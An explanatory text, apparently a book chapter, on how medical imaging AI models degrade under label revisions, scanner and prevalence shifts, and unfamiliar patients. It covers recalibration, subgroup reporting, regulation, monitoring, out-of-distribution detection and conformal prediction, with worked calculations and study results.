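A model trained on labels from before 2014 will keep giving the old grade, and a test on biopsies from the same archive will count that grade as correct. The same problem occurs with an archive that spans the change. If pathologists labelled 70% of the biopsies with such glands under the old rule and 30% under the new one, a network trained with cross-entropy will tend to give pattern 4 a score of about 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it will apply the old rule to every new patient with such glands.

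The remedy is to relabel the old images, which is expensive. Only biopsies that contained pattern 3 under the old rule need rereading, because this revision cannot affect the others, such as benign ones. If a collection has 6,000 biopsies to reread and each takes three minutes, one pathologist needs 300 hours and a panel of three needs 900 in total. Developers who cannot afford that can start with the much smaller validation and test sets, so that they can at least measure how far the model departs from current practice.

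Software can update some of the old labels if the records contain enough detail. A language model can update a label from a report that mentions cribriform glands, but not from one that gives only "Gleason 3+3". If experts marked the growth features and coded rules converted them to grades, changing the rules updates every label. Recording features takes more work at the start, but experts then don't have to relabel the cases when a revision only rearranges those features.

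### Adding patients who are missing from the data

Having a second radiologist regrade the images on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale would not have helped the patients with unexplained knee pain, because the new grades would leave out the same features. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped either if their labels had been Kellgren–Lawrence grades. In the knee study, diversity in the training data helped alongside a label that did not depend on the disputed scale.

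Lotfinia and colleagues tested the effect of racial balance more directly. They trained new image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories and compared them with networks trained on the hospital's natural mix. The differences in false positives persisted in both groups of networks.

That result is a reason not to expect balance alone to solve the problem, but the study did not test adding patients. The team balanced the training set by cutting it from 180,300 images to 27,880, and used the balanced set only in the first stage of training. The final classifiers still learned from the unbalanced data and used one threshold for everyone.

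### Synthetic images

When real patients are hard to find, developers can generate synthetic images. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. One task was to estimate a person's age group from an ultrasound image of the carotid artery in the neck. The real data contained relatively few people aged 44 or under, or 60 or over, so the researchers added synthetic images for those ages.

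| AUC on real patients | Real images only | Real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 44 and under | 0.748 | 0.777 |
| 60 and over | 0.790 | 0.814 |

The gains are modest, and the margins of error overlap. When the team replaced 240 real images with synthetic ones instead of adding to the total, the average AUC was 0.729, compared with 0.719 for real images alone. The synthetic images therefore did not visibly reduce performance, although losing 240 real images might have made little difference anyway. Age is also an unusually convenient target, because the developers know every real patient's age and don't need an expert rule to determine it.

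Peng and colleagues also trained models on synthetic images alone. For pneumonia, these models reached AUCs of 0.792 and 0.877 on two real collections, compared with 0.845 and 0.908 for models trained on the same number of real X-rays. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AUC of 0.792 had been only 0.643 before they cropped out watermarks and unrealistic borders, so the generator can introduce shortcuts of its own.

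A retinal detachment model trained on synthetic images scored 0.963 on a public collection and 0.663 on a private one. An established eye model fell slightly further, from 0.937 to 0.628, so synthetic training is probably not the main reason for the drop. Still, Peng and colleagues warn that the image generator may have seen public test collections during its own training, which would inflate results on them. In several tasks, the models trained on synthetic images overestimated patients' risk despite a good AUC.

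Synthetic images are least likely to help when the expert rule is flawed. A developer who asks an image generator for a knee X-ray with severe osteoarthritis will get the bone spurs and narrow joints that people already describe as severe. The model learned the unidentified features that predicted Black patients' pain from real X-rays and patients' own reports of how much their knees hurt.

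## New scanners, hospitals and disease rates, and how the change is tested

A model that learned a sound rule from accurate labels can still get worse when a hospital replaces its scanner, starts screening healthier people or changes its definition of a disease. These are all distribution shifts, but they need different remedies, so the hospital has to know which one has occurred.

### Three kinds of shift

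| What changes | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The images | A hospital buys a new MRI scanner, and the same prostate now looks brighter and less grainy | Standardise the images, or retrain with images from the new scanner |
| The disease rate | A model from a chest clinic, where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, screens factory workers, of whom 1% have it | Adjust the probabilities and the threshold |
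| The link between image and label | Pathologists move some cribriform glands from Gleason pattern 3 to pattern 4, so the same slide gets a higher grade | Relabel the images |

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call these acquisition shift, prevalence shift and annotation shift. They also describe *manifestation shift*, in which the disease looks different in the body. For instance, tuberculosis often leaves no cavities in the lungs of people with advanced HIV, so a model that relies on cavities will miss it. Neither annotation shift nor manifestation shift has a general mathematical correction, and experts usually have to label new cases.

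To work out which shifts are possible, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. A biopsy result would have stayed the same, because the disease came first and produced the image. One can therefore reasonably hope that images of diseased patients look the same whether the disease is common or rare. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have changed, and for labels like this the main thing to check is whether annotators at the new hospital follow the same conventions.

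Developers can also create a shift when they prepare the training data. If they discard every blurred image, the model will not have been trained on the blurred images it receives from real patients. If they balance the data so that half of the images show disease, the disease rate in training will be higher than in the clinic.

A new scanner can change the correct answer for a given image, as well as how common each kind of image is. If it shows healthy tissue as bright as the old scanner showed tumours, the same pixels can mean a tumour on the old scanner and healthy tissue on the new one. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, misses this case because it classes scanner differences as *covariate shift*, in which the mix of images changes but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Castro and colleagues account for it by treating the patient's anatomy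 as a separate, unseen quantity that each scanner measures imperfectly in its own way.

### The same model at a lower disease rate

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 wherever it is used. For every 1,000 patients, it gives these results:

| Disease rate | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | PPV | Diseased patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 30 |
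| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

The model reads images equally well in every row, but half of its flags are correct in the chest clinic and only one in twelve among the factory workers. A doctor who moves from the clinic to screening the workers and trusts the flags as much as before will send many healthy people for further tests.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on the disease rate itself. If the AUC falls at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, something other than the rate must have changed.

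The model's probabilities do depend on the rate. A network trained where 10% of patients had the disease has absorbed that figure, and its scores will be too high where only 1% have it. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = model's odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The *prior odds* are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image. They equal the disease rate divided by one minus the rate, which is 0.111 at a rate of 10% and 0.0101 at 1%, so the correction divides the model's odds by 11. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 1/11, a probability of 8%. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 0.82, a probability of 45%, so even a patient with that score probably doesn't have tuberculosis.

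The same formula corrects for balanced training data, where the old prior odds are 1. If the true disease rate is 1%, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 8%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested this kind of adjustment on 30 medical image classification tasks. When developers ignored a change in disease rate, the probabilities became unreliable and the old threshold was no longer the best. The adjustment improved decisions and needed only an estimate of the new rate, not newly labelled images.

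### When the correction is invalid

The formula changes only the prior odds, so it is valid only if everything else has stayed the same. Diseased and healthy patients must each look like their counterparts in the training data. The model's probabilities must also have been right at the old disease rate, and the estimate of the new rate must be roughly right.

Moving a model from a clinic to screening often breaks the first condition. People come to a chest clinic because they are coughing, while screening also finds early disease that is harder to see. Suppose sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as a result. Of the 10 workers in 1,000 who have tuberculosis, the model now flags 6, along with the same 99 healthy people. PPV is then 5.7% instead of the 8.3% calculated with the formula. More seriously, the model misses 4 cases instead of 1, which the formula's result does not show.

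The correction is also invalid if the scanner or grading scale changes, or if the model relies on a shortcut feature that is more or less common at the new hospital. The formula multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change which of two patients scores higher. It cannot repair a model that has become worse at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it.

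### Recalibration and local thresholds

A hospital with some labelled patients of its own can check the probabilities directly. If the model gave 100 patients a probability of about 40% and only 20 of them had the disease, it is overestimating the risk. A common remedy is to fit a line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(model's odds)

With b = 1 and a = ln(1/11), or about −2.4, this is exactly the correction for a drop in the disease rate from 10% to 1%. The number b corrects scores that are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The hospital estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer labelled patients than it would to retrain the network.

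The referral threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should refer anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. That probability corresponds to a score of 0.1 at the chest clinic, but to an uncorrected score of 0.55 among the factory workers. A hospital that kept the 0.1 threshold for the factory workers would refer people whose chance of tuberculosis was as low as 1%.

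Some hospitals instead fix the sensitivity, by choosing the score that 95% of their diseased patients exceed. This is simple and doesn't require accurate probabilities. But if a hospital has only 20 such patients, the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two with the lowest scores, and an observed sensitivity of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 76% to 99%.

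### How much models lose at outside hospitals

The size of the loss varies widely. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies with 11,558 patients, in which models used MRI to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour. Sensitivity was 88.9% in internal tests and 83.8% at outside hospitals, while specificity was 83.0% and 80.7%. These figures are pooled, and the studies with external validation may have differed from the rest in other ways, but a loss of a few percentage points is consistent with the modest drops found in earlier reviews.

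Outlining a whole organ can carry over to new hospitals even better. In *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI*, a network that outlines the prostate had a Dice score (a measure of overlap in which 1 is a perfect match) of 0.971 in internal validation and 0.934 at two outside institutions. The score differed little between scanners with stronger magnets (0.935) and weaker ones (0.928). It varied more with the patient's disease, from 0.945 in men without significant cancer to 0.911 in men with high-risk cancer.

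At the other extreme, *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) reports that every neural network it tested was close to guessing on an outside collection. One older method, which feeds a description of the edges in the image to a simple classifier, had an AUC of 0.277. This is worse than guessing, and reversing its answers would have given 0.723. Such consistent errors probably come from a systematic difference between the two collections. The training images were single slices saved as ordinary picture files, while the outside collection held three-dimensional scans with differently defined labels. The result therefore reflects careless transfer between formats more than the method's ability to detect prostate cancer.

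How much performance drops on a new scanner also depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested networks on images from scanners used in training and from new ones, and the networks almost always did worse on the new ones. The loss was greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and very small for CT. This is to be expected, because CT machines report density on a nearly standard scale, whereas the brightness of an MRI image depends on the machine and its settings.

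### Five general-purpose models on newly collected scans

Foundation models for *segmentation*, the task of outlining structures, are meant to work on many organs and kinds of scan without further training. In *How Well Do Segmentation Foundation Models Generalize*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on 13 organs, using scans they had newly collected, which none of the models could have seen in training. One group of 490 patients had a CT scan and a PET scan in the same session. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, in this case a form of sugar, and its outlines are blurrier than CT's.

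| Average Dice score | CT, in the developers' own tests | CT, new scans | PET, same patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Med3D-turbo | 0.790 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| SegVol | 0.793 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| nnInteractive | about 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.342 |
| VISTA3D | 0.711 | 0.838 | 0.010 |
| SAT | 0.756 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| nnU-Net, trained on 10 other scans | – | 0.686 | 0.605 |

The first two columns are not strictly comparable, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the developers tested on other organs and other patients. The last two columns are much easier to compare because the patient, the organs and the disease are the same. VISTA3D's fall from 0.838 to 0.010 must therefore come from the images or from how the software handled them. The failure is not very surprising, since the developers' published results for VISTA3D include no PET scans, but a hospital that knew only the excellent CT result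 might not have expected the software to miss almost everything.

SAT's poor results are harder to explain, because its developers had reported good results on both CT and PET. For the brain on CT, its average score was 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.045, which is what one perfect score and 489 zeros would give. The perfect score may come from a scan without a labelled brain, on which the model correctly marked nothing. If the model had only become less accurate, its markings would still overlap with such a large organ most of the time, so a more likely cause is a mismatch in how the scans were prepared, such as their orientation or brightness scale. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the workflows they tested, rather than the models themselves. That may not matter much to a hospital, since it would also be using the model as part of a workflow.

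The last row of the table shows nnU-Net, a standard segmentation method that the team trained separately for each type of scan on only ten labelled examples. On PET, it beat all five foundation models, which had trained on a very large collection of scans but were unfamiliar with PET. VISTA3D beat it on CT, though that comparison may slightly favour the foundation models, because automatic tools drew the first version of the reference outlines before radiologists corrected them.

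Researchers can use the same paired design to compare scanners. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* did so with men who had a prostate MRI elsewhere and then another at the researchers' own hospital. This pairing is weaker than with PET and CT because time passes between the scans, and doctors may be more likely to repeat a scan that came out badly.

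### Making a model less sensitive to the scanner

One approach is to make the new images look like the old ones. In *histogram matching*, a program ranks the pixels of an image by brightness and gives the darkest 1% the brightness of the darkest 1% in a reference image, and so on up to the brightest. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) applies this to mammograms from different manufacturers' machines. It matches only the breast, because the many identical pixels in the black background would distort the result.

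The task was to classify breast density, the share of the breast made up of dense tissue. In tests on two outside collections, the method consistently reduced the effect of the shift and did better than two established alternatives. There was a risk that it would not work for this task. Dense tissue looks bright, so matching could have erased the differences in density the model was supposed to measure, by giving a fatty breast as many bright pixels as a dense one.

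Another approach is to change how the model is trained. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, summarises a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six such methods. The researchers held out one group of images at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out group. For grading how aggressive a prostate cancer is, ordinary training gave an average AUC of 0.613 on the unfamiliar images, and the best method, FISH, gave 0.678. FISH favours changes to the network that lower the loss on several groups of images at once, on the theory that a feature that helps with every scanner is more likely to reflect the disease than a quirk of one machine.

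The summary describes the improvement as statistically significant, but an AUC of 0.678 is too low to base a patient's treatment on. Yesil reports similar improvements for breast density, but says a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images remained.

Leaving out a whole hospital or scanner at a time is also the right way to test. If developers pool images from five hospitals and split them at random, each hospital contributes to both the training set and the test set. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, notes that such a test measures performance on a known mixture of sites, not at a site absent from the training data. Baris Turkbey of the US National Cancer Institute told the institute that many academic teams don't even test across hospitals; they use only in-house data, and so may miss images from the community hospitals where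 patients often go first.

### How rarely studies report results for subgroups

A good result at an outside hospital is still an average over its patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) examined whether studies also reported results for separate patient groups. They found 545 studies that had validated 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 83 reported how well the product worked in any such group. Both the size of a group and the performance in it were given in 77 studies (14%).

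Those 77 studies covered 52 products, leaving 200 with no study of this kind. Results by race were the rarest, with only 8 studies giving both figures. Only 2 of 27 ultrasound studies reported performance in any subgroup, compared with 24 of 79 chest X-ray studies. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that reporting had improved over time or that it depended on whether the manufacturer funded the study.

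The search ended in November 2024, and one author did most of the work, so the review will have missed some studies. Manufacturers may also have given regulators unpublished results, but a hospital choosing a product cannot use those either.

Walston and colleagues calculate how badly a product could perform in a subgroup without spoiling its average. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the patients, then the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

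S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

One popular chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If every missed case had been a woman, sensitivity in women would have been 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47). A product could have an overall sensitivity of 85% and still miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of the patients.

A real product is unlikely to make all its mistakes in one group, so these figures are limits, not estimates. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the *diseased* patients, which may differ from its share of everyone tested. The calculation still shows how little we can infer about a small group from an average.

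### Why a small subgroup gives a weak result

Suppose a study does report a subgroup, and the software found 18 of the 20 diseased patients in it. The sensitivity is 90%, but with other patients it might have been 16 or 20. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. The Wilson formula, which works reasonably well for small groups, is

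(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of diseased patients and z is 1.96. Here are the results for a measured sensitivity of 90%:

| Diseased patients in the subgroup | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A test on 20 patients with the disease is too small to show whether the software misses almost a third of the cases in this group or almost none. If 1% of the group has the disease, finding 20 cases takes about 2,000 people.

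Comparing two groups takes even more patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study comparing the sexes needs about 140 men and 140 women with tuberculosis when the software has a sensitivity of about 90%. If 10% of those tested have the disease, the study must test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small to compare the sexes.

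Their formula is the usual one for comparing two percentages. With the numbers they enter, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 95% in one sex and 85% in the other. Detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many patients. A study that reports "no significant difference between men and women" may therefore have had little chance of finding one.

### What regulators require

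The FDA's rule for software that guides image acquisition addresses patients unlike those in the tests. The rule, which Innolitics reproduces with the Caption Guidance decision, requires a company to measure performance in representative users and patients under the expected conditions of use. The company must also submit "a thorough discussion on the generalizability" of its clinical results and describe the intended patients in the labelling.

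The rule requires a discussion but sets no minimum number of patients from any group and no minimum performance. It also lets a company justify other evidence in place of new clinical testing, such as results from a physical or virtual model of the patient, or a comparison with a closely related product. Walston and colleagues similarly point out that FDA authorisation or the European CE mark indicates that a product performs properly for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for each group of patients.

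Unfamiliar equipment is easier to exclude than unfamiliar patients. The original Caption Guidance came with a warning to use it with only one model of ultrasound probe. A nurse can check the probe's model number before she starts, but she often cannot tell in advance that a patient's heart is unlike those in the training data.

The same rule requires a protocol for future changes to the software. In it, the company must specify how large a change must be before it could affect safety or effectiveness, how it will test changes within the protocol, and what results will be acceptable. This was an early form of what the FDA now calls a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again each time. Congress added such plans to medical device law in December 2022.

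Suppose a company's plan allows it to retrain its model on images from additional obese patients, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set does not fall. The company can release the retrained model if it passes that test. Extending the product to children would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

This is a sensible way to let companies fix weaknesses quickly, but a test of average performance can miss a decline in a small group of patients. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 92% in 95% of patients and falls from 90% to 70% in the other 5%, the average still rises to 90.9%, and the update passes. A plan can prevent such an update from passing by setting a separate limit for each important group, as long as the test set contains enough patients from each.

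The European Union already requires makers of medical devices to monitor how their products perform after release, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* notes. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including requirements on how representative the training data are. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

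### Monitoring after release

Castro and colleagues point out the basic difficulty with monitoring, which is that new patients arrive without labels. If the hospital already knew who had the disease, it would not need the software. It can still track a good deal without labels:

- the make, model and settings of the scanner, which the image file usually records
- simple properties of the images, such as brightness, contrast and noise
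- the age and sex of the patients
- the share of images that the software rejects
- the distribution of its scores and the share of patients it flags
- how often doctors overrule it

These signals can reveal a change quickly. In Navarre, for example, tracking the share of ungradable retinal examinations could have shown the rise without anyone labelling photographs. A sudden change in brightness in the week after a scanner upgrade is equally easy to spot. Changes in the patients may also show up in the images. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a new disease arriving in a pandemic.

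A change in the images can be harmless, and these figures don't always reveal harm. For example, if a clinic examines 1,000 patients a month and 10% have the disease, the earlier model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 normally flags 18% of all patients. Chance alone moves that figure between about 15.6% and 20.4% from month to month. If sensitivity falls to 0.7, the model misses three times as many patients with the disease, but it still flags 16% of all patients, which is within the usual range.

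In screening, this signal is almost useless for detecting missed disease. At a disease rate of 1%, the model flags 10.8% of people. If it missed every case but raised the same false alarms, it would still flag 9.9%.

Changes in small groups of patients are just as easy to miss in the overall rate. If 2% of patients have had a lung removed and the software starts flagging 30% of them instead of 10%, the overall share of flagged patients rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The hospital would have to track that group separately, and with 20 such patients a month, it would still take a long time to detect the change clearly.

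A change in the link between image and label does not show up in the images or in the scores of existing models, so somebody has to know that the rule has changed. When pathologists moved some cribriform glands to a higher Gleason pattern, the slides, the patients and the models' scores all stayed the same, and no statistical comparison of old and new images could have detected the change.

The rate at which doctors overrule the software is useful, but it will stay low even as accuracy falls if doctors go along with the software's mistakes. In the study of Sonio's fetal ultrasound software, the physicians went along with most of them.

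To measure accuracy, a hospital needs some labels, which it can get by having experts review a random sample of cases or by linking the software's answers to later biopsies and diagnoses. Labels are easy to get for flagged patients, because most of them will have further tests anyway, but missed cases are much harder to find. At a disease rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, experts who reread 1,000 unflagged images would expect to find one missed case. If sensitivity had fallen to 0.7, they would expect three, but chance could easily produce either count at either sensitivity.

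The hospital can review more efficiently by sampling more images with scores just below the threshold, where missed cases are more common, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But this relies on missed cases scoring fairly close to the threshold. A patient whose disease looks unlike anything in the training data may get a very low score, and the review would then seldom include that patient.

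## Recognising an unfamiliar patient and declining to answer

Monitoring can show that a hospital's patients have changed, but it does not help an individual patient whose disease was missing from the training data. To protect her, the software would have to recognise during the examination that her image is unfamiliar and pass the case to a person. A check for poor image quality won't detect this, because an image of a rare tumour can be sharp.

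### Confident answers outside the training classes

A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers usually ends with the *softmax* formula, which turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a chest X-ray network knows three answers:

| Answer | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
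| Pneumonia | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |

The probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of −9, −8 and −5 would give the same probabilities, even though all three are low. An X-ray of a lung tumour, or of a foot, can therefore come out as 94% pneumonia just because its score for pneumonia is higher than the other two.

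Developers can give each disease its own yes/no score instead. That removes the forced choice, but a patient with an unlisted disease may get "no" for every listed disease and look healthy.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that names the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its "grasper" answers had an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which show different instruments. The network seems to have used "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly fit another answer.

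### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

The simplest detector flags any image whose highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.7. It needs no extra training, but it would have missed most of those graspers.

A second method uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes from an image just before the final scores. Developers record the average μ and the spread σ of each number over the training images, then measure how far a new image lies from them. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

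d² = Σ ((fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where fᵢ are the new image's numbers. Say an image is 5 units from the average on two of them, one with a spread of 10 and the other with a spread of 1. The first adds 0.25 to d² and the second adds 25, because a deviation of 5 is ordinary for one and very unusual for the other. The full formula also allows for correlations, and developers usually calculate a separate average for each answer.

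Developers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting values and compare their outputs. If five copies put the probability of pneumonia at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15, that spread is a good reason to ask a doctor. A version that takes less computation, *dropout*, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. However, copies trained on the same images may all give the same wrong answer.

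*Reconstruction error* requires a second network that learns to compress and redraw familiar images. The error is usually the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels, and it should be larger for unfamiliar images. But a small lesion hardly affects an average over a million pixels. *MaRS* (2026) notes that a plain average also treats all errors alike, although unfamiliar images stand out most where familiar ones hardly vary. It therefore weights the errors as the Mahalanobis distance does.

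### Wrong organs and rare diseases

Detecting a scan of the wrong body part is often easy. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, a chest X-ray system flagged all 400 bone X-rays in a test, with few false alarms among 400 chest X-rays. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used reconstruction error to distinguish liver scans from scans of other body parts, with an AUC of 1.00 for brain scans and 0.90 for cervix scans.

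Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on harder cases too. Their three classifiers identified surgical instruments, dividing cells in tumour tissue, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The hard cases, such as other kinds of tumour or brain scans of people who had had a stroke, were fairly similar to the training images. The easy ones showed a different organ or came from a different kind of procedure.

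| AUC for detecting unfamiliar images | Hard cases, average | Easy, cells | Easy, surgery | Easy, brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Dropout | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the hard cases, tests based on the highest probability or on dropout were barely better than guessing at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the highest-probability test also accepted 92% of the unfamiliar ones, while the test based on distance at one late layer accepted 51%.

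Most methods failed even on the "easy" surgical cases. Some were pictures of polyps in the bowel, which the network labelled "no instrument" with high confidence. That label may well have been right, but a detector based on confidence can't alert a doctor that the picture shows the wrong operation.

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the 0.96 in the last row may be misleading. The method combines distances from all the network's layers, including early ones that respond to colours and edges, so it is very good at detecting a different scanner. It separated dog tumours from another laboratory almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images, the closest of these tests to a rare disease on a normal scanner. The developers' procedure also tunes the weights on examples of unfamiliar images, and a hospital has no examples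 of diseases it hasn't anticipated.

The same doubt applies to some other good results. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* reports that reconstruction methods almost perfectly distinguished lymphoma from breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, while some other models had an AUC of about 0.6. The slides of the two diseases came from separate collections, so differences in staining or scanning may have helped. A fairer design is to leave one disease out of the training set and test on images of it from the same collection, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does for its hard cases. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.90 for one method on hard cases in a set of small, standardised medical images, and perfect scores on the easy ones.

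*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that the usual tests are still too easy, because an unfamiliar image can be almost identical to a familiar one, such as the same face with a different expression. A fetal brain that lacks only its cavum poses a similar problem.

When unlisted diseases are rare, most flagged patients will not have one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a disease outside the list, and the hospital uses the late-layer distance with the threshold above. It would flag about 5 of the 10, along with 500 familiar patients. A doctor who reviewed all the flagged patients would find an unlisted disease in about 1 in 100, and might soon stop looking for one.

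A hospital can recognise some unfamiliar patients without a detector. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports that software for finding bleeding in the brain works less well in patients with shunts or pressure probes, mainly because the metal distorts the scan. Those devices are in the patient's record, so a simple rule could send these scans straight to a radiologist.

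### From calibration scores to a set of answers

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach. Instead of one answer, the software gives a set of possible answers, and the set contains the correct one at a guaranteed average rate, called the *coverage*. For a target of 95%, a basic version works like this:

1. Collect n labelled patients who were not used in training, say 99.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
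3. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Here k is 95. Suppose that score is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every answer whose own score is 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for effusion and 5% for each of three other answers, the set is "pneumonia or effusion".

The guarantee comes from ranking the patients' scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even for a bad model, although its sets will be larger.

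Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee doesn't hold if the new patient comes from a different population. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to find tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, met its target on further slides from those hospitals but not on slides from two others. It also missed the target when they changed only how common each answer was. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage. Recalibration can't help with a disease that isn't among the network's possible answers, because no set can contain the correct answer.

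The sets may also be of little use when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could meet a 90% coverage guarantee even if every definite answer it gave were wrong. It would answer "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and give a single wrong answer for the other 10%.

### What the average hides

A coverage of 95% is compatible with 100% in nine tenths of patients and 50% in the rest:

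0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

A milder version of this happened in Mehrtens and colleagues' experiment with seven skin conditions. The predictions met the overall coverage target, but they covered ordinary moles more often than the target and melanoma less often, even though missing a melanoma is more dangerous for patients.

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) both cite proofs that a guarantee for each individual patient is impossible without further assumptions about the data. The usual compromise is *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which calibrates each group of patients separately. Its basic form needs groups that don't overlap, so someone who is over 80 and has an implant must go into a group for that combination.

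For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 calibration patients. With 9, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so only a set containing every possible answer guarantees 95% coverage. Using the highest of the nine scores instead lowers coverage to 90%. Even with 19 patients, the cut-off is the worst score in the group, so one odd patient can determine it. The total number of patients needed grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands and four ancestry groups make 40 combinations, which need at least 760 patients. To find 19 people with an anatomical variant that affects one in 1,000, a hospital would have to examine about 19,000.

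*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the groups are too small. Its models forecast biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease, so they output a range of values rather than a set of diagnoses, but the calibration works the same way. Only about 73 people were available to calibrate each model in the main cohort.

| Coverage in high-risk groups (target 95%) | One calibration for everyone | Separate calibration | Zhong and colleagues' method |
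|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| Severe impairment on a clinical scale | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Low score on a cognitive test | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |

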